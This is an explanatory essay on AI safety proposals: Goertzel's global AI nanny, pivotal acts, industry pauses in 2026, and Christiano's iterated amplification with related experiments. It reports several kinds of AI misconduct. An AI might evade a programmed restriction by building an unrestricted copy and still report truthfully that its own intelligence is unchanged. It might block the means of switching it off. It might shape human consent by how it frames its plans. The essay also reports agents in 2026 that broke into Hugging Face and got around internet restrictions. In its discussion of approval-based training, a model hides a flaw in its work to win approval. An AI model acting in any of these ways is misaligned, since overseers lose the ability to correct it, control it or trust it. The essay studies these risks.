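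The reply underrates the argument, which doesn't depend on the AI having a competitor. As Sotala and Yampolskiy present it, extra resources are useful for nearly any goal, and staying in existence makes any goal more likely to be achieved. A nanny told to abolish disease could always use another laboratory. It would also be explicitly told to stay in charge, since Goertzel wanted its goals to include maintaining its superiority for 200 years. Taken literally, its goal of preventing technologies that threaten its work could include blocking a better way of switching it off, which people would need if they discovered a fault in it.

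The AI nanny's reluctance to become more intelligent might not restrain it either. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AI may treat a programmed restriction as an obstacle to its goals and look for a way around it. It could, for example, build a copy of itself without the restriction. The copy would be a second system, so the original could truthfully report that its own intelligence had not changed. Sotala and Yampolskiy still think that such limits could help control less sophisticated AIs.

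### Judging one AI project

If a company rented a data centre to train an AI to design antibiotics, the nanny would detect the project through its surveillance and have to decide whether to stop it.

The nanny first has to estimate what the finished system will be able to do, preferably before training ends. A system that understands how a molecule kills bacteria may also be able to design one that kills people. It may also have learned enough about programming to improve its own training code. The nanny has no clear boundary for deciding whether such a system counts as dangerous general AI. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Goertzel and Pitt noted that narrow AI shades into AGI and that nobody has managed to draw a line between the two. Testing might help, but a capable system might behave differently when tested.

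Goertzel answered the worry that people might secretly create something more intelligent than the nanny by comparing the nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. This comparison is less reassuring about the company's AI than about its staff. The nanny would probably understand the staff's plans, but their AI may not think like them and might surpass the nanny if training went unexpectedly well.

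Even very accurate predictions would leave a hard choice. Suppose 100,000 AI projects start every year and ten of them are dangerous. A nanny that recognizes 99 per cent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the harmless ones will stop about 1,010 projects a year, about 1,000 of them harmless. It will also miss a dangerous project about once every ten years, or 20 times in two centuries. A stricter nanny could miss fewer, but it would stop more harmless projects, some of which would have saved lives.

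How strict the nanny should be is a question about values. It has to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a large chance of new medicines, and its mandate to abolish disease gives it a reason to favour the medicines. Better forecasts make this comparison more precise, but they don't determine how many lives to risk for a given reduction in danger.

The nanny then has to consider whether a strong majority of people would oppose closing the company if they knew about it in advance. Their answer may depend on whether somebody describes the closure as "stopping an unlicensed weapons risk" or "destroying a cure for drug-resistant infections", and both descriptions could be accurate. The commenter on Althaus's post pointed out that an AI could influence such reactions by how it presents a plan, split an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces, or act in ways too complicated for people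 to understand and oppose. People might also come to trust the nanny so much that they never object to anything.

Finally, the company's founders may argue that the nanny has misunderstood its goals. They have inside knowledge and a strong interest in the outcome. To decide whether they are right, the nanny needs a view of what its goals mean, which is what they dispute.

The nanny would need much less judgement if it simply banned every training run above a fixed amount of computing, whatever the system was for. Inspectors could apply this rule, and companies could predict which runs would be allowed. But it would forbid large harmless projects and permit small dangerous ones, and it would weaken over time. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after ten years a run just under the limit would achieve what had once required about 1,000 times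 as much computing. Somebody would have to keep lowering the limit, which would take the same judgement about danger that the rule was supposed to replace.

### Simpler nannies

Turchin and colleagues look for a nanny that is less intelligent and so easier to control. They describe four levels:

| Level | What does the policing |
|---|---|
| 1 | A surveillance network with little intelligence, which enforces a ban on self-improving AI |
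| 2 | A very large AI built on neural networks and stored knowledge, or an "AI king" based on a human mind |
| 3 | A network of narrow AIs acting as police |
| 4 | Goertzel's full nanny |

The simpler versions are based on the idea that Goertzel's nanny may be far more intelligent than its job requires. Another commenter on Althaus's post thought the same, noting that anyone who already controlled the robots, factories and buildings would need only mildly intelligent software to do a great deal of good. A surveillance network also doesn't need to understand medicine or abolish scarcity, so its designers could leave those goals out and make fewer mistakes in specifying its goals.

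Turchin and colleagues suggest that a nanny made of many opaque neural networks would be unable to improve itself and too large to escape onto the internet. Opacity now looks like a weak safeguard against self-improvement. Today's language models are also opaque, but they already do much of the work of building their successors, because writing better training code does not require reading their own weights.

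The "AI king" would be an *upload*, a human mind copied into a computer and run faster than a biological brain. Because its advantage would come from speed, it might keep ordinary human values without anyone having to write them down. Turchin and colleagues admit that this is technically, politically and morally controversial. Sotala and Yampolskiy, discussing human-like AI in general, note that people have often abused power and that even a relatively small brain injury can greatly change someone's behaviour. They also doubt that uploading will arrive before AGI, since it may require imitating a brain in great detail.

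*First human upload as AI Nanny*, another of Turchin's papers, accepts that uploading is lagging behind. It considers two substitutes, a working model of a human mind and a group of people equipped with narrow AI. With the second, the group would decide what to forbid, and the software would watch and report. The software would be unlikely to pursue goals of its own, but everyone else would have to trust the group.

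### Who installs the nanny, and does it ever leave?

Goertzel accepted that installing a nanny would require something like a world government. Either some group would switch it on without asking anyone else, or the most powerful states would cooperate much more closely than they did in 2011. He thought both were conceivable and that the second would become easier as leaders came to appreciate the risks.

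Turchin and colleagues are less hopeful about a peaceful route. They think states might give up enough sovereignty only after a frightening accident, such as an AI-based computer virus that wrecks infrastructure in many countries. The unilateral route could start a war. If an AI built in the United States stopped a Chinese project by force, this might count as an attack under international law. A rival that learned of such a plan might strike first, so even the intention to build the nanny could be dangerous. And if several projects were nearly finished, their AIs might fight each other.

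Consent is a further difficulty. The nanny avoids actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about them, but it predicts their opposition instead of holding a vote. The seven goals include no vote on whether to have a nanny and no protection for a minority against the majority. The surveillance would affect everybody, including people who had never done anything dangerous. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected major political resistance to it and cited a warning that people would sabotage a system that violated their privacy too much.

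The builders might also include a secret override so that the nanny obeyed only them. Goertzel replied that this would be risky for them, because others who suspected it might capture and torture them to get the password. He preferred to reduce the danger by developing the nanny through an open, international and democratic process. The threat of capture would deter the builders only until they switched the nanny on, because anyone with the password would then also control the nanny's robots.

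Another commenter on LessWrong doubted that a temporary ruler would give up power on time. He gave the example of British income tax, which Sir Robert Peel introduced in 1842 as a temporary measure. It still expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time. Goertzel had already suggested that if people still didn't know how to create a good singularity after 200 years, they could launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control.

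Strictly speaking, Goertzel's nanny must eventually hand control to a more intelligent AI, not back to people. But it must also prevent threatening technologies, and a more intelligent AI is an obvious example. The LessWrong commenter who worried about definitions therefore asked how anyone could develop the successor. The AI policy researcher Carl Shulman suggested that the ban should apply only to unauthorized or unsupervised work. That removes the contradiction, but it requires someone to authorize the work.

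The time limit is also ambiguous. A duty to hand over "within 200 years" seems to allow an earlier handover if a good successor is ready, but Goertzel said that if people solved the problem after 20 years, they would have to wait the remaining 180.

LessWrong's page mentions a nanny that steps down when certain conditions are met instead of on a fixed date. This avoids the risk that the nanny might have to hand the world to an AI that nobody yet trusts. But if the condition were something like "when people know how to build a safe superintelligence", a nanny with too strict a standard would never leave. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also allows for a permanent nanny, so endless rule was one of the versions Goertzel considered as well as a way for the plan to fail.

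He also imagined someone discovering a fatal flaw soon after the nanny started work, too late to undo the mistake, and answered this objection only with "Oops."

Goertzel defended the nanny by arguing that it only had to be better than the alternatives. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that it seemed promising but that it was unclear whether anyone could make it work. They did not include it among the proposals they considered most promising, which in the medium term were regulation, human enhancement and ways of confining or limiting AI systems.

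### Vulnerable worlds and pivotal acts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave a more careful version of Goertzel's second and third premises. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asked what would have happened if making a nuclear bomb had required only some metal, some glass and an electric current. Any angry individual could then have destroyed a city, and the discovery could not have been undone.

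Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He did not claim to know that the hypothesis was true.

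Bostrom's most extreme remedy resembles the simplest of Turchin's nannies. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious activity, and human officers would examine whatever it flagged. Bostrom acknowledged that such a system could support a worldwide tyranny. Unlike Goertzel, he left people in charge, so his plan doesn't depend on giving a superhuman AI the right goals. He also paid more attention to dangers from states. Wearable cameras would not help if two governments each had a strong reason to launch a nuclear attack first, so he treated global governance as a separate requirement.

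Other writers on AI safety have argued about a much shorter intervention, the *pivotal act*. Yudkowsky uses the term for something that the builders of the first powerful AI do with it to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic one. *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives the example of using the AI to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, as a stand-in for the sort of action required, not as a recommendation. An AI built for one limited job would need fewer goals than a nanny that had to govern people for 200 years.

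Yudkowsky did not think this made the AI safe. He knew of no pivotal act that a weak, harmless system could carry out. An AI that could destroy every GPU in the world despite government resistance would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection to the nanny applies here too, since people would still have to trust a system powerful enough to perform the narrower task.

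In a 2022 essay on LessWrong, the researcher Andrew Critch objected to the intention itself. He argued that a laboratory planning to shut down its rivals by force would give them good reason to distrust it and to speed up their own work. He also rejected the assumption that only the laboratory could act. Convincing demonstrations of danger might persuade governments and other institutions to impose controls, and these institutions would have more legitimacy than a private company. This is also a reply to Goertzel's third premise, that people's ability to monitor technology will fall ever further behind.

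In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano thought that the idea of a pivotal act was misguided. He expected aligned AI systems to reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risks and taking opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit, so no single action would have to be decisive. This depends on a fairly gradual takeoff, because a very fast one may not leave enough time for small contributions to add up.

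### Can people slow AI down without a nanny?

Goertzel's first premise, that nobody can halt technology, was more plausible for technology in general than for AI today. Unlike dangerous mathematical research, which someone could do on paper, advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialized chips. Turchin and colleagues counted about 200 chip factories worldwide, each costing billions of dollars. They thought that closing them might slow AI drastically, although enough chips might already exist. Sotala and Yampolskiy also observed that large investments in research are fairly easy to detect and that many technologies have been regulated internationally.

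Events in 2026 offer a better test. In July, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

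OpenAI went further in September, saying it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models and resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

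These cases contradict the strongest reading of the premise, because they show that a leading company can stop work on its most valuable product, at great expense, when it is worried enough. But they fit Goertzel's reasoning about competition quite well. While OpenAI held back, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

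*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a 12 September essay by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a way to deal with the competition. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

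Governments have done less. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, but not on any limits on AI development.

Nobody has tested whether all the leading developers could stop together. The pauses so far lasted weeks or have no fixed end, and each company decided when to begin its own. Most followed a specific failure, which is roughly how Turchin and colleagues expected cooperation to start. A longer halt would require each company to know that its rivals had stopped too. Goertzel would have had a machine check this by watching everyone. Evaluators stationed in a few companies could do part of the checking without watching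 anyone else, as long as the computing needed for dangerous AI remains too expensive for most other people to buy.

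## How does iterated amplification train a stronger model from a weaker one?

Goertzel wanted to delay stronger AI, whereas Christiano looked for a way to build it safely without falling behind. If Christiano's training method produced systems about as capable as the dangerous alternatives, competitors would lose little by using it. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes a hopeful scenario in which two countries in an AI arms race both use the method. In this scenario, their systems stay under their operators' control and help negotiate a treaty.

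### Copying people or surpassing them

Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, begins with a trade-off between safety and ability. Suppose developers try to train an excellent personal assistant by rewarding it according to how satisfied its client is with the eventual results of its actions. It might discover ways of working that no human assistant has thought of. But satisfaction is only a stand-in for what the client wants, and even a reward that is almost right could lead a very capable system to do something disastrous.

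The developers could instead train the assistant to imitate a human expert. This keeps it within the range of known human behaviour, which makes misalignment less likely but also stops it from becoming much better than the expert. A middle course is to have a person rate each choice by how reasonable it looks, without waiting for the results. The assistant is then limited by what that person can judge.

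Iterated amplification is meant to escape the trade-off by changing whom the model imitates. A model that works roughly as a person does can run much faster than that person, and many copies of it can run at once. The person can give parts of a job to the copies and combine the results into something better than the person or the model could produce alone. The next model is then trained to imitate the whole team.

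### A person with copies of the model

In *Capability amplification* (2019), Christiano gives an example that takes about twenty seconds. Somebody asks whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and the model answers that it doesn't know. A person using the model asks it how to measure solubility, and it replies that you measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much of each dissolves in a litre, gets 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The model had all the facts needed to answer the original question but had not combined them.

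Christiano and colleagues write X for the model, H for the person, and Amplifyᴴ(X) for H working with several copies of X. In the amplification step, H takes a question Q, thinks of a subquestion Q₁, and puts it to a copy of X, which returns an answer A₁. H can use A₁ in choosing Q₂, and continues for a fixed number of subquestions before combining the answers into a final answer A. In the distillation step, X learns to produce A directly from Q.

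H doesn't have to take in the whole problem. If the question is about the risks of a hundred-page engineering design, H can look at small parts of the document as needed and keep dividing the question until each piece depends on a few isolated facts.

The team doesn't have to be efficient either. If ten copies under H's direction do 10 per cent better than one copy alone, X can still learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, so the method can handle jobs that a human team would struggle to divide. Christiano and colleagues add that H avoids the rivalries and conflicting interests of a human team, because X trains only to solve the problem it is given. However, inner alignment could still fail.

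### Four processes at once

Amplification and distillation need not take turns. In the 2018 paper, four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with the help of X, and the system records each subquestion, each of X's answers and H's final answer.
2. A second model, H′, trains on these records to predict H's decisions, both in choosing subquestions and in giving final answers.
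3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of X. The system stores each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on the stored pairs, learning to predict the answer from the question.

Using H′ saves H's time. X may need far more examples than a person could work through, but H′ can learn from fewer because it only has to learn how H divides questions and combines answers, while X does the rest. H′ has to keep learning as X changes, because H may ask a different follow-up question after a good answer than after a useless one. The system therefore collects H's decisions throughout training. To keep the process stable, H′ uses a running average of X's recent versions instead of the latest one.

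The designers must also choose which questions to sample. These have to include the subquestions H is likely to ask as well as the questions people care about. Otherwise X gets no practice at the subquestions and can't give H useful help with them.

### How a useless model becomes useful

X's first answers are random, so they don't help H. But H can answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then leave the easy parts of slightly harder questions to X, and X learns to answer those questions too. As X improves, H's role shifts from answering questions toward coordinating X's work. Eventually H might even ask X which subquestions to ask.

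Iterated amplification requires a person who can split a large task into clear parts and can also do the smallest tasks. In OpenAI's example of defending a computer network, the parts include attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. One of the smallest tasks is deciding whether a single line in a log file is suspicious. Training then has to cover all the tasks between the smallest ones and the full task.

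According to *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, each round produces a model that is better than the old one but much weaker than the team that trained it. Suppose ability could be measured on a single scale, and each round of amplification raised it by 20 per cent before distillation lost 10 per cent of the result. Each round would leave the model 8 per cent better, and 30 rounds would make it about ten times as capable. As with seed AI, the gains could shrink from round to round.

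One of the paper's puzzles shows the process on a small scale. A permutation is a rearrangement, in this case of the numbers from 1 to 64. Let σ(x) be the number that x moves to, and σᵏ(x) the number it reaches after k moves. X sees the whole permutation and has to find σᵏ(x) for any k from 2 to 63. H, which in these experiments is a hand-written program and not a person, doesn't see the permutation. It can look up a single move and always gets the correct answer, but it has to ask X about most longer sequences. Its rule is to halve the number of moves:

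σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To make 13 moves, H splits them into 6, 6 and 1. It splits 6 into 3 and 3, and it can make 3 moves with three lookups. Take a small permutation of the numbers from 1 to 8, in which each number moves to the next one in this loop:

1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 3 → 6 → 1

Once X has learned to answer the shorter questions, training looks like this:

| Question | What H does | Answer that X learns from |
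|---|---|---|
| σ³(1) | Looks up three moves: 4, 7, 2 | 2 |
| σ⁶(1) | Asks X for σ³(1) and gets 2, then asks for σ³(2) and gets 3 | 3 |
| σ¹³(1) | Asks X for σ⁶(1) and gets 3, asks for σ⁶(3) and gets 8, then looks up σ(8) and gets 5 | 5 |

H needs only three questions to make the 13 moves. Without X, H would need 13 lookups to follow its rule all the way down, the same number as making the moves one at a time.

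Training keeps supplying new permutations, so X can't memorize that the answer is 5 and has to learn a method that works for any permutation. It can learn 2 and 3 moves from H's lookups, then 4 to 7 moves, then 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63. Until X is reliable at 6 moves, its training examples for 13 moves will contain many errors. H needs two correct 6-move answers in a row to work out 13 moves, so if X is right about 6 moves 95 per cent of the time, H will be right about 13 moves only about 90 per cent of the time.

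X trains on the questions and final answers, not on the steps in the middle column, so it doesn't have to follow H's method. In the small example, a model might learn that the loop contains eight numbers, so 13 moves lead to the same place as 5. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But a person who approves every step in the middle column has approved only how the system makes training data, and X may reach its answers in a way that nobody has examined.

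### AlphaGo Zero and the missing scoreboard

Anyone can check an answer to the permutation puzzle by following the moves, but there is no such check for a comparison of two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask copies of X to estimate the costs, forecast how many people will travel and look for risks. H then has to decide, for example, how much extra delay to accept in return for lower building costs. X learns what counts as a good design only from judgements like this, so it has to learn the goal and the skill at the same time.

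AlphaGo Zero learned Go through a similar cycle but had a clear measure of success. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* explains that the program's neural network learned to quickly predict which move the program would eventually choose and who would win. The program amplified the network by using these predictions to guide a 1,600-step search through possible continuations, which generally found a better move than the network alone. It then distilled the result by training the network to pick that move directly, which made the next search better too.

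Every game of Go has a winner, even if both sides play at random. The results therefore keep correcting AlphaGo Zero's judgement, while an error in H's judgement about transit systems could pass into X and stay there. In a comment on his post, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the experiments.

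The comparison is also of little use for understanding alignment. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, points out that people often measure a Go program's success on a single scale, without separating its ability from its alignment. A Go program that gets better at winning gets better at what its makers want, but a more capable personal assistant might only be better at deceiving its client.

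For the same reason, Christiano did not want to use AlphaGo Zero's search as the amplification step outside Go. A powerful search for ways to achieve a simple goal in the real world could find harmful ones. He hoped that an aligned model given longer to think would become more capable while still trying to do what people wanted.

Deep Cogito now uses the name "iterated distillation and amplification" for its own method. According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, the method uses extra computing to find better solutions, then trains the model to reproduce the improved reasoning. This description includes the feedback loop but not Christiano's use of a person's judgement to define the goal.

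### The ideal limit, HCH

If X could imitate its overseer perfectly, its first version would answer as H does alone. The second would answer as H does with several helpers as good as H, and the third as H does when those helpers have helpers of their own. Christiano calls the limit of this process *HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies in the same way.

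The number of people grows very quickly. If each person asks five subquestions, there are 5 questions at the first level, 25 at the second and 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, at the tenth. The ten levels together contain about 12.2 million questions. At an hour per question, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 6,100 years to answer them all. HCH has no fixed depth, so it could be far larger. Training X makes it possible to run one model and get roughly the answer that such a tree of people would give.

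The tree is useful only if questions become easier on the way down, because a question that was always passed on unchanged would never be answered.

No real model could match HCH exactly, because that would take unlimited data, model capacity and training time, as Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. HCH is still useful for judging the method, because if HCH couldn't do a task, more rounds of imitation wouldn't teach X to do it.

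In *Capability amplification*, Christiano describes a difficult case in which people who have never come across calculus must together write a very good textbook on general relativity. Each person in the tree works for only one day. That may be too short for anyone to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who would somehow have to write correct explanations of something none of them understands individually.

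He calls a way of behaving *reachable* if a chain of models leads to it from a blank start and each model in the chain is no better than the amplified version of the one before. An *obstruction* is a gap that no such chain can cross. For example, if the textbook can't be written in this way, there is an obstruction somewhere between people who know no calculus and a system that can teach general relativity.

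Cotra's summary assumes that at least some people are above a threshold of general ability, where with enough time, memory and equally intelligent helpers, they could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. Hubinger mentions that this assumption could fail because some problems may need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce by dividing up the work.

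### What has to hold in every round

The argument for safety resembles a mathematical proof by induction. It has three conditions: the process starts with something aligned, amplification turns an aligned model into an aligned team, and distillation turns an aligned team into an aligned model. If all three hold, every later model is aligned. If amplification or distillation fails to preserve alignment even once, the argument no longer shows that later models are aligned.

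The 2018 paper starts with H, because X is useless at first and H can ignore it. H therefore has to want to help and make careful decisions. Cotra's summary starts instead with a model that can already do almost everything a human assistant can. One reader, citing a discussion with Christiano, commented that this was misleading. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* suggests starting with a question-answering system that knows a great deal but has so little time to think that it can't do anything dangerous without its overseer being able to recognize it.

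Amplification can fail even if every copy is trying to help. In one of the FAQ's examples, a client wants YouTube to earn more money. One group of copies suggests increasing the number of views, and another group takes on that task without knowing its purpose. The second group triples the figure by counting every view three times. Both groups have done their jobs, but the client hasn't got what it wanted. H can prevent this by explaining the purpose of each subquestion, but that makes the subquestions longer and harder to answer.

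Distillation has to preserve the team's goals as well as the quality of its answers. X might copy the team's ordinary answers accurately but lose a rare habit, such as stopping to ask the client before doing something irreversible. It might also learn a different goal that produces the same answers in training.

According to the FAQ, Christiano wanted each round to preserve something closer to corrigibility, so that a model would ask when it was unsure what its overseer would approve of. He did not expect a detailed picture of human values to survive a hundred layers of delegation undistorted. There is less to pass on with corrigibility, but every round still has to preserve it.

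### Imitating the overseer or earning its approval

In the 2018 experiments, X learned by imitation, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use rewards instead. Hubinger treats the two methods as separate schemes, *imitative amplification* and *approval-based amplification*. In the second, X proposes an answer, H and the copies of X judge it, and X is trained to maximize their approval.

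For the transit system, imitation would train X to write the report the team would have written. If X were instead rewarded for the team's approval, it could propose a route nobody on the team had thought of and earn a high score because the team saw that it was good. People often find it easier to recognize a good idea than to have one, so these rewards could produce a more capable model than imitation would. They could also teach X to write a report that hides a flaw well enough to convince the team. X would then look better than it was until the flaw came to light, which might be years after the line opened.

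Rewards also change the limit of the process. HCH contains only people, so its safety depends on how those people behave. With rewards, the tree has alternating layers of people and models, and each model is trained to get the approval of a person who consults an earlier model. Hubinger considers it quite difficult to guarantee that such a tree is aligned. Reward training still leads to HCH in the special case where H scores each answer by how close it is to the one H would have given before seeing it, but then H cannot reward ideas that H would not have had.

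Christiano's full plan combined the two methods, although *Paul's research agenda FAQ* says people often mistakenly think distillation would use imitation alone. Imitation was mainly a way to get each new model started. Most of the assurance would come from rewards set with the amplified team's help and from training on situations designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. The reward would depend on whether the team approved of each action and the model's explanation for it, not on distant results. This resembles the middle course in Cotra's trade-off, except that the judge is now the amplified team, which is more capable than an unaided person.

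Thorough checks would take a lot of work, so the team would run them at random and penalize deception heavily. Suppose it audits one answer in 100 and a model gains one point by cheating without being caught. If every audit of a cheating answer catches the deception, a penalty of more than 99 points means that cheating loses points on average. The audits would rely on the model's own explanations of its reasoning, and the FAQ says nothing guarantees that these are true. It argues only that honesty is probably the easiest way for a model to earn a high reward when its overseer can question it in enough detail.

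## Has training by decomposition worked in experiments?

Iterated amplification worked in 2018 on small puzzles with known answers, where a program took the person's place. Later experiments tried parts of the scheme on harder tasks. People divided up real problems in some of these experiments, while language models did the dividing in others. A few of the research groups that used language models this way then trained a model on the results. None of the experiments described here combined all these parts over many rounds on a task that people couldn't judge.

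### Five puzzles in 2018

Christiano and colleagues trained their model, X, on five kinds of puzzle. One was the permutation puzzle. In the others, X had to:

- find the value of a variable defined by a chain of up to 64 assignments;
- add up a function's values over every input that matches a pattern;
- find the shortest distance between two points in a network;
- work out which of several separate trees a point belongs to.

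For the network puzzle, the hand-written program that replaced the person asked X for the first point on the route, asked how far that point was from the destination, and added one. For comparison, OpenAI trained a model directly on the correct answers, which is called supervised learning. X learned almost as quickly, though it never saw the correct answer to a whole question unless the program had worked it out with X's help. OpenAI explained that the goal was to match supervised learning with less information, not to beat it.

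The team called the decomposing program between 6,000 times (for the assignments) and 24,000 times (for the shortest paths), while supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. At one a minute, a person would need 400 hours to make 24,000 decisions and more than 80 working years to label ten million examples. Training needed so few calls to the program because H′, the second model, learned to copy its decisions. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more examples.

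The method used about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning. The system called X and H′ three to ten times each to produce one training answer. X then trained on that answer about ten times, so producing the answers took roughly as much computation as learning from them.

These results show that a model can learn steadily from a team that includes earlier versions of itself, even when nobody gives it the answers. This was not obvious beforehand, because errors in X's answers pass into its own training data. But the conditions were favourable, since the program always divided questions sensibly and got correct answers to the simplest ones. The training questions were also chosen to cover the subquestions X would face.

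Christiano and colleagues said the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions people would produce. OpenAI planned to involve people later.

### Can people divide up real problems?

Ought, a nonprofit research organization, was already studying this question under the name *factored cognition*, which means solving a hard problem by dividing it among people who each see only a small part. By July 2018, it had run only informal experiments in which one person used its question-answering app, Mosaic, according to its *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018). This is a weak test, because someone who divides a question and then answers all the parts remembers what the parts are for. Ought planned a trial with about five people to find out how much harder the work becomes when they are isolated.

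Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) described a second app, Relay, for seeing how people divide up work when they don't have to use a tree of questions and answers. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* reports a related experiment in which people worked on a puzzle for a short time and then handed it on. One commenter recalled a puzzle that needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. Somebody could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the whole puzzle. Such a step is easy to delegate because it is easy to describe and its result is easy to use. In many problems, somebody has to understand most of the problem before they can find a step like this.

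Ought reported a more formal experiment in January 2020. Ought wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews and showed each participant one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants caught some false claims because a step looked implausible. But they often disagreed about which steps were valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. It expected better results from larger argument trees, more kinds of evidence and different instructions.

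Disappointing results on this scale don't refute iterated amplification, which relies on trees far larger than any group of volunteers could work through. The size of those trees also makes the central assumption hard to test with people alone, because if a small tree fails, a supporter can always say that a larger one might have worked.

OpenAI got round the shortage of people by training a model to do most of the work. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, trained the language model GPT-3 to summarize short sections of a book, then to summarize the summaries, and so on until one was left. People wrote sample summaries and chose the better of two of the model's attempts. Someone judging a later summary could compare it with the summaries it was based on instead of reading the book.

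The summaries were sensible, and about 5 per cent of them matched the quality of human-written ones. Many, however, read like a list of events and lacked the coherence of a human summary. Dividing a book into sections can also lose information permanently. A clue in the second chapter of a detective story may look trivial to anyone who hasn't read the ending, and if the section's summary omits it, the higher-level summaries built from that summary can't recover it.

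This was much closer to Christiano's proposal than the puzzles were, because the model was trained on people's judgements and helped people make them. But training improved only the individual steps. The finished system still had to work through the whole tree for every new book, whereas X was meant to learn to answer directly.

Ought's *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) used language models without training them. A person wrote a program that split a question about a research paper into smaller questions for the model. Over several rounds, the person looked for the step that went wrong and divided or rewrote it. Accuracy rose from 25 to 65 per cent for describing the placebo used in a medical trial, from 53 to 70 per cent for judging whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38 to 69 per cent for questions about papers on language processing. The results show that people can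 find useful ways to divide some real tasks when they can see which answers are wrong.

These experiments used much weaker models than today's, and a person had to plan how to divide each task. Language models can now do some of that planning.

### Models that delegate to other models

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, and its answers often get worse as the text gets longer. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) addresses this by keeping the text outside the model. The model writes short programs that search the text, cut it into pieces and send the pieces to other copies of the model or to a smaller model. It sees brief extracts from the results and can then write another program or answer.

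The questions in one test require comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, although the list was short enough for it to read at once. It scored 43.9 when it could write programs but not delegate, and 58.0 when it could also send pieces of the task to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. The score reached 76.0 when the smaller model could also delegate, up to three levels deep. Delegation clearly helped here, but more than half of the improvement came from writing programs.

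More delegation can also make the results worse. On questions about large collections of computer code, another model, Qwen3-Coder, scored 66.0 without delegating and 44.0 with three levels of delegation. It often made programming errors, and each helper that could delegate added another opportunity for one. Iterated amplification needs a team of copies to do better than a single copy of the model, and adding copies doesn't guarantee this if the coordinator is poor.

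How the problem is divided matters too. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7 per cent alone and 50.6 per cent as a recursive model. With hints from the researchers about how to break up the problems, it scored 65.6 per cent. In mathematics, delegating without hints reduced its score from 26.0 to 5.6 per cent, while delegating with hints raised it to 32.0 per cent. A person who knows how to divide a task can therefore still improve the results a great deal, as Christiano assumed.

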